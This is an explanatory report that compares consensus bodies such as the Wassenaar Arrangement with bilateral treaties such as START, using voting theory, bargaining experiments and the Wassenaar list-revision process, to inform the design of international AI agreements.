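# Consensus Bodies and Bilateral Treaties in Arms Control: The Wassenaar Arrangement, START and the Design of AI Agreements

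## What is the difference between a consensus body and a bilateral treaty?

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they hold or the military technology they sell. They have mostly done this in two ways. One is through a consensus body, a group of states that meets regularly to set common rules and in which any member can block a decision. An example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. The other is through a bilateral treaty between two rivals, which binds only them. The United States signed the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. Researchers who think about an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to both forms for guidance, and one lesson they have drawn is that consensus bodies stall while bilateral treaties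 break. Its terms need to be clarified before it can be tested, because "consensus" and "bilateral" do not describe the same kind of thing.

### Consensus, unanimity and qualified majority

In diplomacy, a body can decide by consensus without everyone agreeing. The most exact definition comes from trade law, in a footnote to the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under it, a WTO body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects to the proposal. The South Centre's *Analytical Note on Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026) splits this into three conditions: there must be a meeting, members must be present, and none of them may formally object. InforMEA's *Formal objection*, a glossary entry for negotiators, describes an objection as an oral or written statement telling the meeting that a delegation opposes adoption.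 A delegation that dislikes a proposal therefore does not block consensus if it stays silent or is absent.

Diplomats do not all accept this meaning. At the conference that negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, Mexico held that consensus has no established definition. Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* compares this with the stance of the president of the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, who wanted that conference to work by consensus but to keep the procedure in a gentleman's agreement, outside the written rules. The WTO wording has the advantage that an observer can apply it by checking whether anyone objected.

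Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every member must say yes, and silence is not enough. A qualified majority is a fixed share of the votes above one half. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty banning those weapons, has a 41-member Executive Council that generally decides by a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes.

Suppose that in a body of 42 states, 39 want to add a new type of sensor to a list, two have no opinion and one is opposed. Under a two-thirds rule, the sensor is added. Under consensus, it is not added if the opponent objects openly. If the opponent decides the dispute is not worth having and stays silent, the proposal passes by consensus. It would still fail under unanimity, because three members have not voted yes.

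Some consensus rules allow a vote when consensus fails. Steptoe's *Tensions Between Consensus and Voting in WTO Decision Making* notes that WTO members who cannot reach consensus must decide by voting, unless the WTO agreement provides otherwise. One exception is adding a trade deal among only some members to the WTO's rulebook. This requires consensus, so a single objection can block it. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making* reports that in February 2025 a handful of the organisation's 166 members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce. Wassenaar's founding document has no voting clause.

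### The two cases

The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after the suburb of The Hague where its founders agreed in 1995 to set it up. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee of 17 states that had restricted the sale of sensitive goods to communist countries, and it included Russia, which had been a target of CoCom's restrictions. Thirty-three states started it in 1996, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page now lists 42, not including China. The members agree on two lists of items whose export requires a government licence. One covers munitions, and the other covers dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and telecommunications equipment. Each government applies the lists through its own law, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), leaves every decision to approve or refuse a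 sale to the exporting state alone. The commitments are politically binding, but a member that ignores them does not violate a treaty. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it a voluntary association without any formal means of enforcing compliance. It has no inspectors, and one member may approve a sale that another has refused.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991, and it took effect in 1994. START II never entered into force. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. START I and New START legally bound each side to keep its long-range missiles, bombers and warheads below numerical ceilings, and gave the other side ways to check. Article XI of New START allowed each party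 to inspect the other's missile, submarine and air bases, in addition to watching by satellite and exchanging data (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010, "The World and Japan" Database). START I and New START each also had a small commission in which the parties settled questions of implementation. New START's was the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). New START had a ten-year term, which the parties could extend by up to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* recounts that the Biden administration sought the full five years and Russia accepted. The extension moved the expiry date to 5 February 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *New START*.

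### Three properties that people run together

Wassenaar is a consensus body and New START is a bilateral treaty, but these labels describe different features of an agreement and are not alternatives. "Consensus" refers to a decision rule, "bilateral" to the number of parties, and "treaty" to legal status. Existing agreements combine these features in many ways.

| Agreement | Parties | How its members decide | Legal force |
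|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | Consensus | Political commitment |
| World Trade Organization | 166 | Consensus, with voting as a fallback on some questions | Treaty |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41, elected from 193 | Two-thirds majority on most questions | Treaty |
| START I, from 1992 | 5 | Consent of all, which silence can supply | Treaty |
| New START | 2 | Agreement of both | Treaty |

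WTO members decide by consensus and still have binding legal duties, so Wassenaar's consensus rule does not explain why its commitments are not legally binding. Wassenaar's founders could have written a treaty and kept the rule. A binding treaty also does not necessarily provide for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding and has 187 parties, but it has no formal system for verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance.

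START I began as a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union dissolved, its long-range weapons were on the territory of four new states, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and all four became parties alongside the United States. The treaty still had two sides for most purposes, but strictly speaking, only New START was bilateral throughout its life. START I became plurilateral, meaning that it was an agreement among a limited group of states, as Wassenaar is.

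### The claim and what it rests on

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which looks to past security agreements for guidance on AI, compares consensus bodies and bilateral treaties in two sentences of a passage on how agreements balance power between nations. It says that bodies that rely heavily on consensus, such as Wassenaar, "can lead to gridlock and limit an agreement's adaptability". Adaptability here means how quickly and how far an agreement can change its rules when technology or circumstances change. The paper adds that bilateral agreements like START can avoid gridlock but may break down under geopolitical events, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

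The paper consists of short descriptive case studies of five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the OPCW, Wassenaar and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each, it describes the arrangement's purpose and powers, how its members govern it, and what happened when a state seemed not to comply. Such case studies are a reasonable way to collect ideas, but they are weak evidence that one form of agreement causes one kind of failure. The paper uses "can" and "may" and does not claim to have established this.

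The paper's most obvious gap is that it doesn't measure gridlock. It doesn't count the proposals that Wassenaar members made and lost, report how long a list change takes, or estimate what would have passed by vote. Its evidence is that Russia has used its seat to impede updates to the control lists, for which it cites the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The fact sheet describes this more mildly, as obstruction "on occasion". Occasional obstruction might be a nuisance or crippling, depending on which items it stopped, and the fact sheet gives no examples.

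The five cases were chosen because they all concern dual-use technology, and only Wassenaar and START provide a contrast between consensus and bilateral agreements. Those two differ in the number of parties, in legal force, in whether they include inspections, and in subject matter, since Wassenaar coordinates sales to outsiders and START caps the parties' own arsenals. With so many differences and only two cases, it is impossible to tell which difference explains the outcomes.

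The same passage contains a case that fits neither half of the lesson. Wasil and colleagues observe that success can depend on whether key nations follow through, and they mention the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Iran made that deal with six other powers, and it was badly damaged when one of them, the United States, left in 2018. Wasil and colleagues attribute this to the willingness of key nations, which may be a better explanation than either the decision rule or the number of parties.

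### A consensus body of two

A more basic difficulty is that, by Wasil and colleagues' own account, the decision rule is one of the few things that Wassenaar and START have in common. They write that START I's commission decided by consensus, with both parties having to agree on resolutions and interpretations, and that New START's BCC also made decisions by consensus.

The official record supports them on the substance, though not quite on the wording. The US State Department's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, *New START ABA*, lists matters on which the parties may "agree" in the BCC and mentions no voting rule, which would be pointless between two parties. A decision of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012) shows the practice. On 7 February 2012 in Geneva, the American and Russian delegations decided that each country would hand over telemetric information, the flight data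 that a missile broadcasts during a test, on one launch from the previous year. The text names one American and one Russian commissioner, and the exchange required both sides to agree.

A bilateral treaty is in this sense a rather strict consensus body with two members. Under the WTO definition, an absent member cannot block a decision, but a commission of two cannot decide anything if either party is absent. One of the US government's complaints against Russia in January 2023 was that the BCC had not held a session since October 2021. By the definitions above, New START ran mostly on unanimity, with exceptions for small matters. For example, a party's list of the types of aircraft that could carry inspectors stood unless the other party objected within ten days.

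START I had five parties, but its rule on silence was more forgiving than the two-party treaty's. In the version of the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, once the United States and at least one other party had signed an agreement in the commission, a party that had not signed and then said nothing for 30 days normally counted as having consented.

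If Wassenaar stalls and START does not, the need for everyone's consent cannot be the whole reason, since both require it. The number of members might explain the difference, because any of 42 governments can block a decision in Wassenaar, compared with two in START. The interests of the particular states involved might also explain it.

### Gridlock and breakdown

The two failures in the claim also differ in kind. In gridlock, a body keeps meeting but cannot make new decisions that most of its members want. Its old decisions stay in force, so it may go on doing useful work for years while its rules slowly go out of date. In a breakdown, one party suspends the agreement or withdraws, or the agreement expires and nothing replaces it. The agreement then stops constraining its parties, and there may be no rules left to update.

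On this definition, a body of two cannot be gridlocked, because a majority of two is both members, and if both want a decision, they have it. Bilateral treaties therefore avoid gridlock by definition, and the history of START cannot confirm or refute this. A more useful test is whether one party often wants a change and fails to get it, which certainly happens between two parties. In the second half of 2020, the Trump administration tried and failed to negotiate a short extension of New START, according to the Congressional Research Service. The WTO dispute over electronic commerce shows that a veto can block a decision, but not that most members wanted that decision, because the 66 members behind the request were well under half of the membership.

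The effect of a failure to agree depends on whether the existing agreement expires. In 2020 the pandemic forced Wassenaar to cancel all its planned meetings, and the members took no decisions on the control lists. According to NTI, the 2019 lists remained in force. Wassenaar's *Initial Elements* contain no expiry date, so a year without agreement leaves every existing control in place. New START did have an end date, and when its two parties failed to agree on a successor by February 2026, the treaty expired and its limits lapsed.

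## Why does consensus produce stalemate, and why do states still choose it?

### The arithmetic of many vetoes

Suppose each member of a body has a 98% chance of letting a proposal pass, and each decides independently. With two members, the chance that neither objects is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%. With 42 members, the chance that none objects is 0.98^42, or 43%. More than half of the larger body's proposals fail, even though each of its members is just as likely to agree as each member of the pair. To match the pair's success rate, each of the 42 would need a 99.9% chance of letting a proposal pass.

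A two-thirds rule almost removes the problem, because 15 of the 42 members must oppose a proposal to defeat it. The difference between this rule and consensus grows as members become less likely to agree.

| Chance that each member accepts | Two members, both needed | 42 members, consensus | 42 members, two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 81% | 1.2% | Almost 100% |
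| 80% | 64% | 0.009% | 99% |

These figures assume that members decide independently, but allies consult one another and tend to object together or not at all. If the 42 members formed five blocs, and each bloc had a single view and a 98% chance of accepting, consensus would succeed 90% of the time. If all 42 always thought alike, it would succeed 98% of the time, and adding members who shared their view would not lower that rate.

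If one member is determined to block the proposal, consensus is impossible in a body of any size, though a larger body has more members who might become that opponent. Under a two-thirds rule, the same opponent would need 14 allies to block the proposal in a body of 42. Russia's objections at Wassenaar look more like those of a determined opponent than like chance disagreement among 42 independent governments, so the 43% figure is a poor guide to that case, where the outcome depends on how far apart the members' aims are.

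### A status quo that nobody can move

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around this point in *Veto Players* (2002), a book mainly about national governments. A veto player is anyone who must agree before existing policy can change. Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. An additional veto player makes change harder, in his theory, only if its preferences fall outside the range the others already cover.

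Suppose three states, A, B and C, must agree on the performance level above which a sensor needs an export licence. A wants the level at 20, B at 50 and C at 80, and each prefers a level closer to its own ideal. The level is now 40. A rejects any increase and C rejects any cut, so the level stays where it is. This is gridlock in the sense defined earlier, because B and C would both like to raise the level to 50 but cannot.

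The members would be equally stuck at any other level between 20 and 80. If the level were 10, all three would want an increase, and A would accept any new level below 30, because 30 is as far above its ideal of 20 as 10 is below it.

A fourth member with an ideal of 60 would not change the range in which the level is stuck. Another 38 members with ideals between 20 and 80 would not change it either, because A and C already block everything the newcomers might want to block. A single newcomer with an ideal of 95, however, would widen the range. By this reasoning, a body of 42 is no more rigid than a treaty between two rivals who are as far apart as the body's two most distant members.

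States' preferences can change as technology improves. In this example, better sensors raise each state's ideal level by 10 a year while the agreed level stays at 40. After two years A's ideal has reached 40, so A still has no reason to change the agreed level. In the third year A's ideal is 50, so all three states now favour an increase. Even then, A will accept nothing above 60, although B wants 80. If two votes out of three were enough, B and C could have raised the level every year. A consensus body can therefore update its rules when its members' preferences shift in the same direction, but it does so late and at the pace of its most reluctant member.

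Under consensus, A might still stay silent and let an increase from 40 to 41 pass, if it cares more about the goodwill it would lose by objecting openly than about the change.

The example also leaves out trades. If members were negotiating over lasers as well as sensors, A might accept a higher level for one in return for a lower level for the other, and a package could pass even if each half would fail alone. But somebody has to negotiate the package, and members who know that their consent is required can demand concessions for it.

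### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made that charge part of a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a self-interested person choosing a committee's voting rule before she knows which side of its future disputes she will be on. She weighs two kinds of cost, as *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) explains the argument.

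External costs are the harm a member suffers when others take decisions against her interests. They are highest when any single member can act for the whole group, fall as the rule requires more members to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can veto whatever would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise as more members must agree, from a lone decision-maker who has nobody to bargain with to unanimity, where every member can hold out for a concession. A member choosing the voting rule would pick the share of votes that minimizes the two costs combined, which will often be less than everyone.

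The voting threshold a member wants depends on what the committee may decide and how many members it has. A member will want a higher threshold where a decision could do it great damage, and can tolerate a lower one if the charter keeps the most dangerous questions out of the committee's reach. Buchanan and Tullock conjectured that decision costs rise with the number of members, and rise more steeply the closer the rule comes to unanimity. They concluded that unanimity may suit small groups but not large ones. If they are right, that would count in favour of unanimity in a two-party commission and against it in a 42-member plenary.

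One objection to unanimity is that it blocks proposals that would bring large gains to many members and a small loss to a few. Miller and Vanberg, who attribute this criticism to Guttman (1998), reply that if the gains exceed the losses, the winners can compensate the losers, so there must be some version of the project that everyone would accept. That is right in principle, but the members still have to haggle over the compensation. And a government that opposes an export control because it wants the buyer to have the technology may not accept any compensation the others would offer.

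Under unanimity, a member might be more willing to accept a mediocre offer, to avoid being the one who blocks the deal. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people bargain harder when they hold a veto, but they did not test this.

### Delay in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg ran the test on 48 students at Oxford. In each of 15 periods, groups of three had £20 to divide. All three members proposed a split and voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one proposal at random to count. A proposal needed two votes to pass in half of the sessions and three in the other half. If the chosen proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Standard game theory predicts that groups will agree without delay under either rule. The proposer should offer a partner what that partner could expect from waiting, about 30% of the money, and the partner should accept.

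In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% passed under unanimity. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but Miller and Vanberg warn that their main test may overstate the significance because it treats the votes as independent, when the same students voted many times.

Part of the gap is mechanical, since three yes votes are harder to get than two. But individual students were also more likely to reject low offers when each held a veto. When the offer was at the level that theory predicts they should accept, 64% of responders rejected it under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Above that level, about nine in ten accepted, with no detectable difference between the rules.

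The likely reason is that refusal is risky under majority rule. The next proposer can leave the refuser out, and in the last ten periods more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one player nothing. Nobody can be left out under unanimity, so holding out is safe. In the 22 cases where a student turned down an offer under unanimity and bargaining went on, the average refused offer was 28% and the average offer in the next round was 32%. The money had meanwhile shrunk from £20 to £18, so the refuser's offer rose by only 16 pence, from £5.60 to £5.76. Twenty-two cases are too few to prove much, but they match Buchanan and Tullock's account.

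Unanimity also gave the protection they had described, since nearly every proposal under it gave each player at least 30%.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the exercise with groups of different sizes. Proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, and unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in small and large groups alike. But the extra delay from unanimity was no greater in larger groups, which goes against the conjecture that group size and a strict voting rule compound each other's effect on delay. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players could talk before anyone made a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end with a poor fallback payment for everyone. Groups that needed unanimity talked longer.

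A group does better to delay agreement if the sum to be divided may grow. The theoretical work that *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) extends finds that majority rule can lead members to settle too early. A member of the current winning coalition may be left out of the next one, so she takes a share of the smaller sum now. Under unanimity, any agreement needs her consent, so she can wait without risking exclusion.

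In the laboratory experiments, no student could end up worse off with an agreement than without one, so all of them wanted a deal and argued only about its terms. In arms control, a state that faces a new control on its own exports may prefer no deal at all. The experiments therefore measure bargaining over terms but not refusal on principle, which a shrinking pot of money will not overcome.

### When nobody can compel the losers

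Requiring consent from every state makes decisions hard to reach, so it is puzzling that states choose this rule so often. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, like most theories of voting, assumes that the losing side will comply. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) drops this assumption. In its model, each country is sovereign, and no outside power can force it to carry out a decision it voted against. An earlier working paper, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003), sets out the steps of the argument.

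In the model, a group of N states must repeatedly choose whether to take a joint action that works only if all of them take part. If it succeeds, each state gains a benefit B. To take part, some states must give up a low amount L, which is less than B, and others a high amount H, which is more than B. Before an issue comes up, no state knows whether it will face L or H.

If an outside power could enforce decisions, the states would want to act whenever the total benefit exceeds the total cost. The ideal threshold would then be N × (H − B)/(H − L) votes, rounded up. With 42 states (N), a benefit of 1 (B), a low cost of 0.5 (L) and a high cost of 2 (H), the threshold is 28 votes, or two thirds. Each supporter gains 0.5 and each opponent loses 1, so the group breaks even when supporters outnumber opponents two to one.

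Without an enforcer, a state on the losing side can simply stay out. It saves H − B, which is 1 in the example, and the other states respond by never cooperating again. The state complies only if that future loss is at least as large:

H − B ≤ U × d/(1 − d)

Here U is what membership is worth to a state at an average meeting, and d is how much a state values a gain at the next meeting compared with the same gain today, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each state has an 80% chance of being a supporter, nearly every vote passes, and U is about 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. The condition requires d to be at least 0.83. If governments are impatient, expect to lose office soon, or belong to a body that seldom decides anything, d is lower, so states that lose a vote defect and the two-thirds rule collapses.

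Under unanimity there are no losers, so no state has a reason to defect, whatever the value of d. A compromise threshold does not help, because raising it from two thirds to nine tenths would leave fewer losers, but each would still gain 1 by staying out. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule switches directly from the ideal majority to unanimity.

A rule that states can sustain may still produce very few decisions. In the same example, unanimity would be the best rule available to the 42 states, even though they would all support a proposal only about once in 12,000 attempts.

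In the model, majority voting should be more common where governments are stable and often make decisions together. It should also be more common among states that want similar things, which is surprising because unanimity would seem easiest for them. The more often these states agree, the more the organisation is worth to them, and the more a state that loses a vote would give up by wrecking it. Where a body handles both sensitive and technical questions, it may be best to require unanimity on the sensitive ones and a majority on the rest. Maggi and Morelli point to the European Union, which decides most issues by majority but keeps unanimity for foreign and security policy. Payments to the losing side make majority rule easier to sustain, though not if states care too little about the future.

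On most of these counts, arms control is poorly suited to majority voting. The stakes are high, the parties are often rivals, and nobody can force them to comply. Wassenaar fits the model fairly well, since each government still licenses its own exports. If its members adopted a two-thirds rule and voted 28 to 14 to add a sensor to the control list, the 14 could still export it.

Two of the model's assumptions fit arms control less well. The first is that one defector ruins the joint action for everyone. If 41 states restrict a technology and the 42nd keeps selling it, the restrictions may still slow a buyer down, especially if the 42nd does not make the best version. A vote could then be worth having even if the outvoted state ignores it. The second assumption is that no state can predict which side of the next dispute it will be on. Two nuclear rivals usually can, and so can a state that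 the other members are trying to keep technology from.

### Who gains from the choice

States that can predict which side of a dispute they will be on choose rules to suit themselves. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016), a draft study by a Stanford political scientist, gives an example from the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. Supporters of a consensus rule believed it would give them a veto over limits on emissions. The governments that wanted limits saw this too, and pressed for majority rule.

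Consensus can also help powerful states get things done. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) distinguishes two kinds of bargaining in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When states bargain by the rules, a consensus leaves all of them better off, in roughly equal measure. When they bargain by power, strong states use leverage from outside the rules, which gives the formally equal vetoes what Steinberg calls invisible weights. The outcome then favours the strong and may leave some members worse off than before. Weak states can still use their vetoes but have good reasons not to, and a consensus rule counts their silence as agreement.

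It is less clear why a strong state would accept consensus rather than demand more votes for itself. In Gould's summary, Steinberg sees two advantages. Discussion shows strong states what weak ones will accept, so they can shape a proposal that goes as far as possible and still passes. Governments are also more likely to carry out a decision that nobody objected to, because it looks legitimate. Gould finds the evidence only partly convincing. Of the two completed trade rounds Steinberg examined, the Uruguay Round's outcome favoured the United States and the European Community, but the Tokyo Round's outcome better reflected what developing countries wanted.

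The history of consensus gives some support to the argument from power. By the 1960s, GATT members had come to vote only on waivers and the admission of new members, according to *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021), a post about O'Hara's history of the consensus norm. When decolonisation left the richer countries outnumbered in international bodies, they pushed for consensus in several of them, including the UN's trade and development conference. Majority rule would have given the new states control, and consensus prevented that without openly giving the richer countries extra votes.

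This kind of pressure works on states weaker than those applying it. It explains how 166 WTO members can sometimes agree, but it does little against a great power that has decided to object, and in the nuclear treaties the only other party was a great power.

### What rules international organisations use

In her draft, Gould also coded the decision rules of 219 intergovernmental organisations from their founding documents. Consensus was the main rule in 27% of those founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. It was most common among peace and security organisations, at 64%, and least common among banks, most of which weight votes by financial contribution. Unanimity was rare, used by 15% of organisations with fewer than 30 members and by none with more than 61.

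These figures are some evidence against the idea that powerful states are behind the trend. In Gould's statistical model, organisations that the United States helped to found were no more likely to use consensus than others. Organisations with more democratic founding members were more likely to use it. Gould attributes this to secrecy, because without a recorded vote an elected government can make concessions abroad that its voters never see. These findings are correlations, though, and American founding membership is a crude measure of power.

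An earlier dataset by Blake and Payton covers 266 organisations founded after 1943 and sorts their rules into unanimity, majority and weighted voting. According to Gould, larger organisations tended to choose majority rule, as Buchanan and Tullock would predict. Banks, commodity agreements and other organisations that relied on a few important contributors tended to weight their votes. The evidence was mixed on whether bodies dealing with states' core security and economic interests preferred unanimity.

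The two datasets give different results on how an organisation's size relates to its voting rule. In some versions of Gould's model, organisations with more founding members were more likely to use consensus. The results probably differ mainly because Blake and Payton count consensus as a form of unanimity, while Gould separates them. The datasets also have only 90 organisations in common. If Gould is right to separate them, the growth in unanimity that Blake and Payton recorded was really growth in consensus, and large organisations that would never require 60 members to vote in favour are willing to require that none of the 60 objects.

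The German research institute GIGA (2017) found that governments had increasingly given up their vetoes and endorsed majority decisions over the preceding decades. This can be true alongside the retreat from voting that others describe, since organisations can write voting rules into their charters and then seldom use them. Lockwood Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules but that many often decide by consensus anyway.

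In organisations that can vote but usually decide by consensus, the voting rule still affects decisions. At the International Monetary Fund, where members' votes depend on their financial share, the chair of the executive board usually sums up the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. The Fund defines this, as Gould quotes it, as a position backed by directors with enough votes to win. A director who objects knows that she would lose a vote, so she bargains for a concession and then gives way. Wassenaar has no voting rule to fall back on, so a member that objects cannot be outvoted.

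## How does the Wassenaar Arrangement change its control lists?

Wassenaar's members spend most of each year finding objections and negotiating them away before the one meeting that takes formal decisions.

### The path of a proposal

The idea for a change can come from many places, such as a licensing officer who sees exporters misreading an entry, a defence ministry that notices a gap, or a company that needs a licence for something its foreign rivals sell freely (Evans, 2014, *Revising export control lists*). Only a government can submit the proposal, using a form whose thirteen sections include the present text, the proposed text, the technical justification, and whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement. A 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for example, included the argument that they were light and efficient enough to make a portable weapon for dazzling people.

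Varesi (2022), who works on export controls at the US Commerce Department, sets out the calendar for an American proposal in *Multilateral Regimes for Export Regulation*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the proposals and later writes the agreed changes into US regulations.

| Month | Stage | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| October | Deadline for sending proposals to BIS | 0 |
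| November | US agencies begin their review | 1 |
| February | The US submits its proposals and receives those of other members | 4 |
| March or April | First meeting of the Experts Group | 5–6 |
| June | Informal technical talks | 8 |
| September or October | Final meeting of the Experts Group | 11–12 |
| December | The plenary decides | 14 |
| April to September | BIS puts the changes into US regulations | 18–23 |

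Most of the negotiation happens in the Experts Group, which consists of technical delegates from the member governments. Its formal meetings usually last two weeks. The delegates sort the proposals, set up working groups for the harder ones and may offer counter-proposals. At the end of the first meeting, they poll every member on every proposal. Each sponsor then knows who opposes its proposal and can spend the summer looking for a definition or threshold that the opponents will accept.

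If the experts agree in the autumn, they send the text to the plenary, the annual meeting of all the members. The plenary lasts two days and must also cover the budget and policy documents. Most of the officials who attend have not taken part in the technical talks. A member that withholds its approval there is expected to explain why in a political statement. According to Evans, an unspoken aim of the Experts Group is to settle every political dispute before the plenary so that no member withholds approval there.

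A change approved in December has no effect on exporters until their governments put it into national law. Evans reports that this takes no time in countries that use the Wassenaar lists directly, and almost a year in some that must translate the text or fit it into a different list. Expertise France, a French government agency, notes that changes to the European Union's list must appear in 24 languages. In the United States, the delay varies from year to year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the December 2010 changes into effect on 20 May 2011, about five months later (BIS, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2011). The December 2017 changes took more than ten months (BIS, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2018). After the 2021 plenary, BIS added controls on four technologies in August 2022 and left the rest until 2023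 (BIS, *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions*).

### What else needs consensus

Policy questions go to the General Working Group, which meets for a few days in May and October and drafts guidance instead of list entries. In 2001 it produced a one-paragraph statement that transferring controlled technology is a risk whatever the medium. In 2006 it added two pages of advice on how governments should control such transfers.

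A small secretariat in Vienna supports the meetings and keeps a record of past list changes and the reasons for them. The chairs rotate among the members. A chair can persuade a reluctant member but cannot overrule it. Most chairs serve for a year, but the Experts Group asks its chair to stay for two because the job requires technical knowledge that many chairs acquire only in their first year. In 2026 South Korea chairs the plenary and the Netherlands chairs the Experts Group, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

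The plenary takes all its decisions by consensus, including those on the control lists, the budget, guidance documents, appointments and the admission of new members. The Wassenaar Arrangement announced that its members agreed in 2022 on a Hungarian diplomat as the next head of the secretariat. Admission can take years. President Obama announced American support for India's membership in November 2010, and, according to NTI's chronology, the members admitted India in December 2017.

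Because so many decisions require consensus, a government can hold up one to gain leverage over another. Evans notes in a footnote that several states have vetoed all list changes in a given year to make a larger political point. He is writing about export control groups in general and names neither the states nor the years, but he published this in 2014, so such vetoes predate the disputes that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

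### Does a new technology take three years?

Adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published in late 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS gives no source for the figure. It may come from an unwritten rule, described by Evans, that a proposal can stay under consideration for three years before its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

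On the American calendar, a proposal that succeeds in its first annual round reaches the plenary 10 months after its formal submission in February, and one that succeeds in its third round takes 34 months. Three years is therefore about right as an upper limit on the time from submission to adoption, unless the sponsor has to reformulate the proposal and start again. It is too short for the whole process, from the October deadline to the new US regulation, which takes 18 to 23 months for a proposal that succeeds in the first round and 42 to 47 months for one that succeeds in the third.

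Even a two-year process can be too slow for controls on computers. Wassenaar inherited a definition of controlled computers based on "composite theoretical performance", a measure that officials had invented for export control and that no manufacturer used. Evans writes that in the 1990s a change to the threshold took around two years to go from proposal to national law, and computer performance was likely to double in that time. Members therefore had to guess how fast ordinary commercial machines would be when the new threshold took effect. Later, users could link many ordinary computers into one powerful system, which made a limit on individual machines much less useful.

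Consensus does not account for all of this time. *Multilateral Regimes for Export Regulation* also includes a case presented by Wesley Johnson, a microbiologist at BIS. It comes from the Australia Group, in which states coordinate controls on chemical and biological items, also by consensus. The idea of controlling DNA synthesizers, machines that build genetic material from a digital sequence, arose in a US compliance review of a manufacturer in May 2014. The formal proposal followed in June 2016, consensus in February 2017 and the American regulation in April 2018. Of those 47 months, 25 came before the proposal, eight between the proposal and consensus, and 14 after consensus. The consensus rule may still have lengthened the preparation, because a government that needs everyone's agreement has reason to test opinion before it submits a proposal.

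### How many changes the members agreed before 2022

In 2014 Evans estimated that a normal year brings roughly 60 proposals, and in 2022 Varesi gave a range of 70 to more than 100. Griffiths (2020), then head of the secretariat, reported in his presentation *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates* that members considered 102 proposals in 2019 and agreed to about 52% of them. That is about 53 changes, or one for every 25 entries on the two lists.

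If the 42 members had decided independently, a 52% success rate would mean that each of them accepted about 98.5% of proposals. The 49 or so proposals that failed were not necessarily stopped by a lone veto, since some probably had little support and the experts can carry a proposal over to the next year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, another consensus body that includes both Russia and China, had a similar rate. By Evans's count, it approved 54 of about 120 proposals in a review that ran from 2010 to 2013. Either group was gridlocked only if most members wanted the proposals that failed, and the totals do not show whether they did.

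The totals also count a trivial change the same as an important one. Varesi's categories range from new controls to editorial corrections. In 2021 members removed certain fluorinated silicone fluids from the list and added software for designing advanced transistors. The new entries in 2019 covered cyber-warfare software, tools for extracting data from seized devices, and sub-orbital vehicles. Members made no changes in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the meetings. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that in 2019 the export control groups kept making progress on technical work such as list amendments, in contrast to politically sensitive work such as sharing intelligence about buyers.

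### What Wassenaar kept and lost from CoCom

CoCom, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced, had far more power over its members but was not obviously quicker to change its lists. Any member could veto additions or removals, according to NTI. Evans writes that after large cuts in 1954 and 1958, the lists stayed largely the same for twenty years, even though technology and trade changed. In 1990, as the Soviet bloc was collapsing, senior officials had to set aside the normal review process to remove whole categories.

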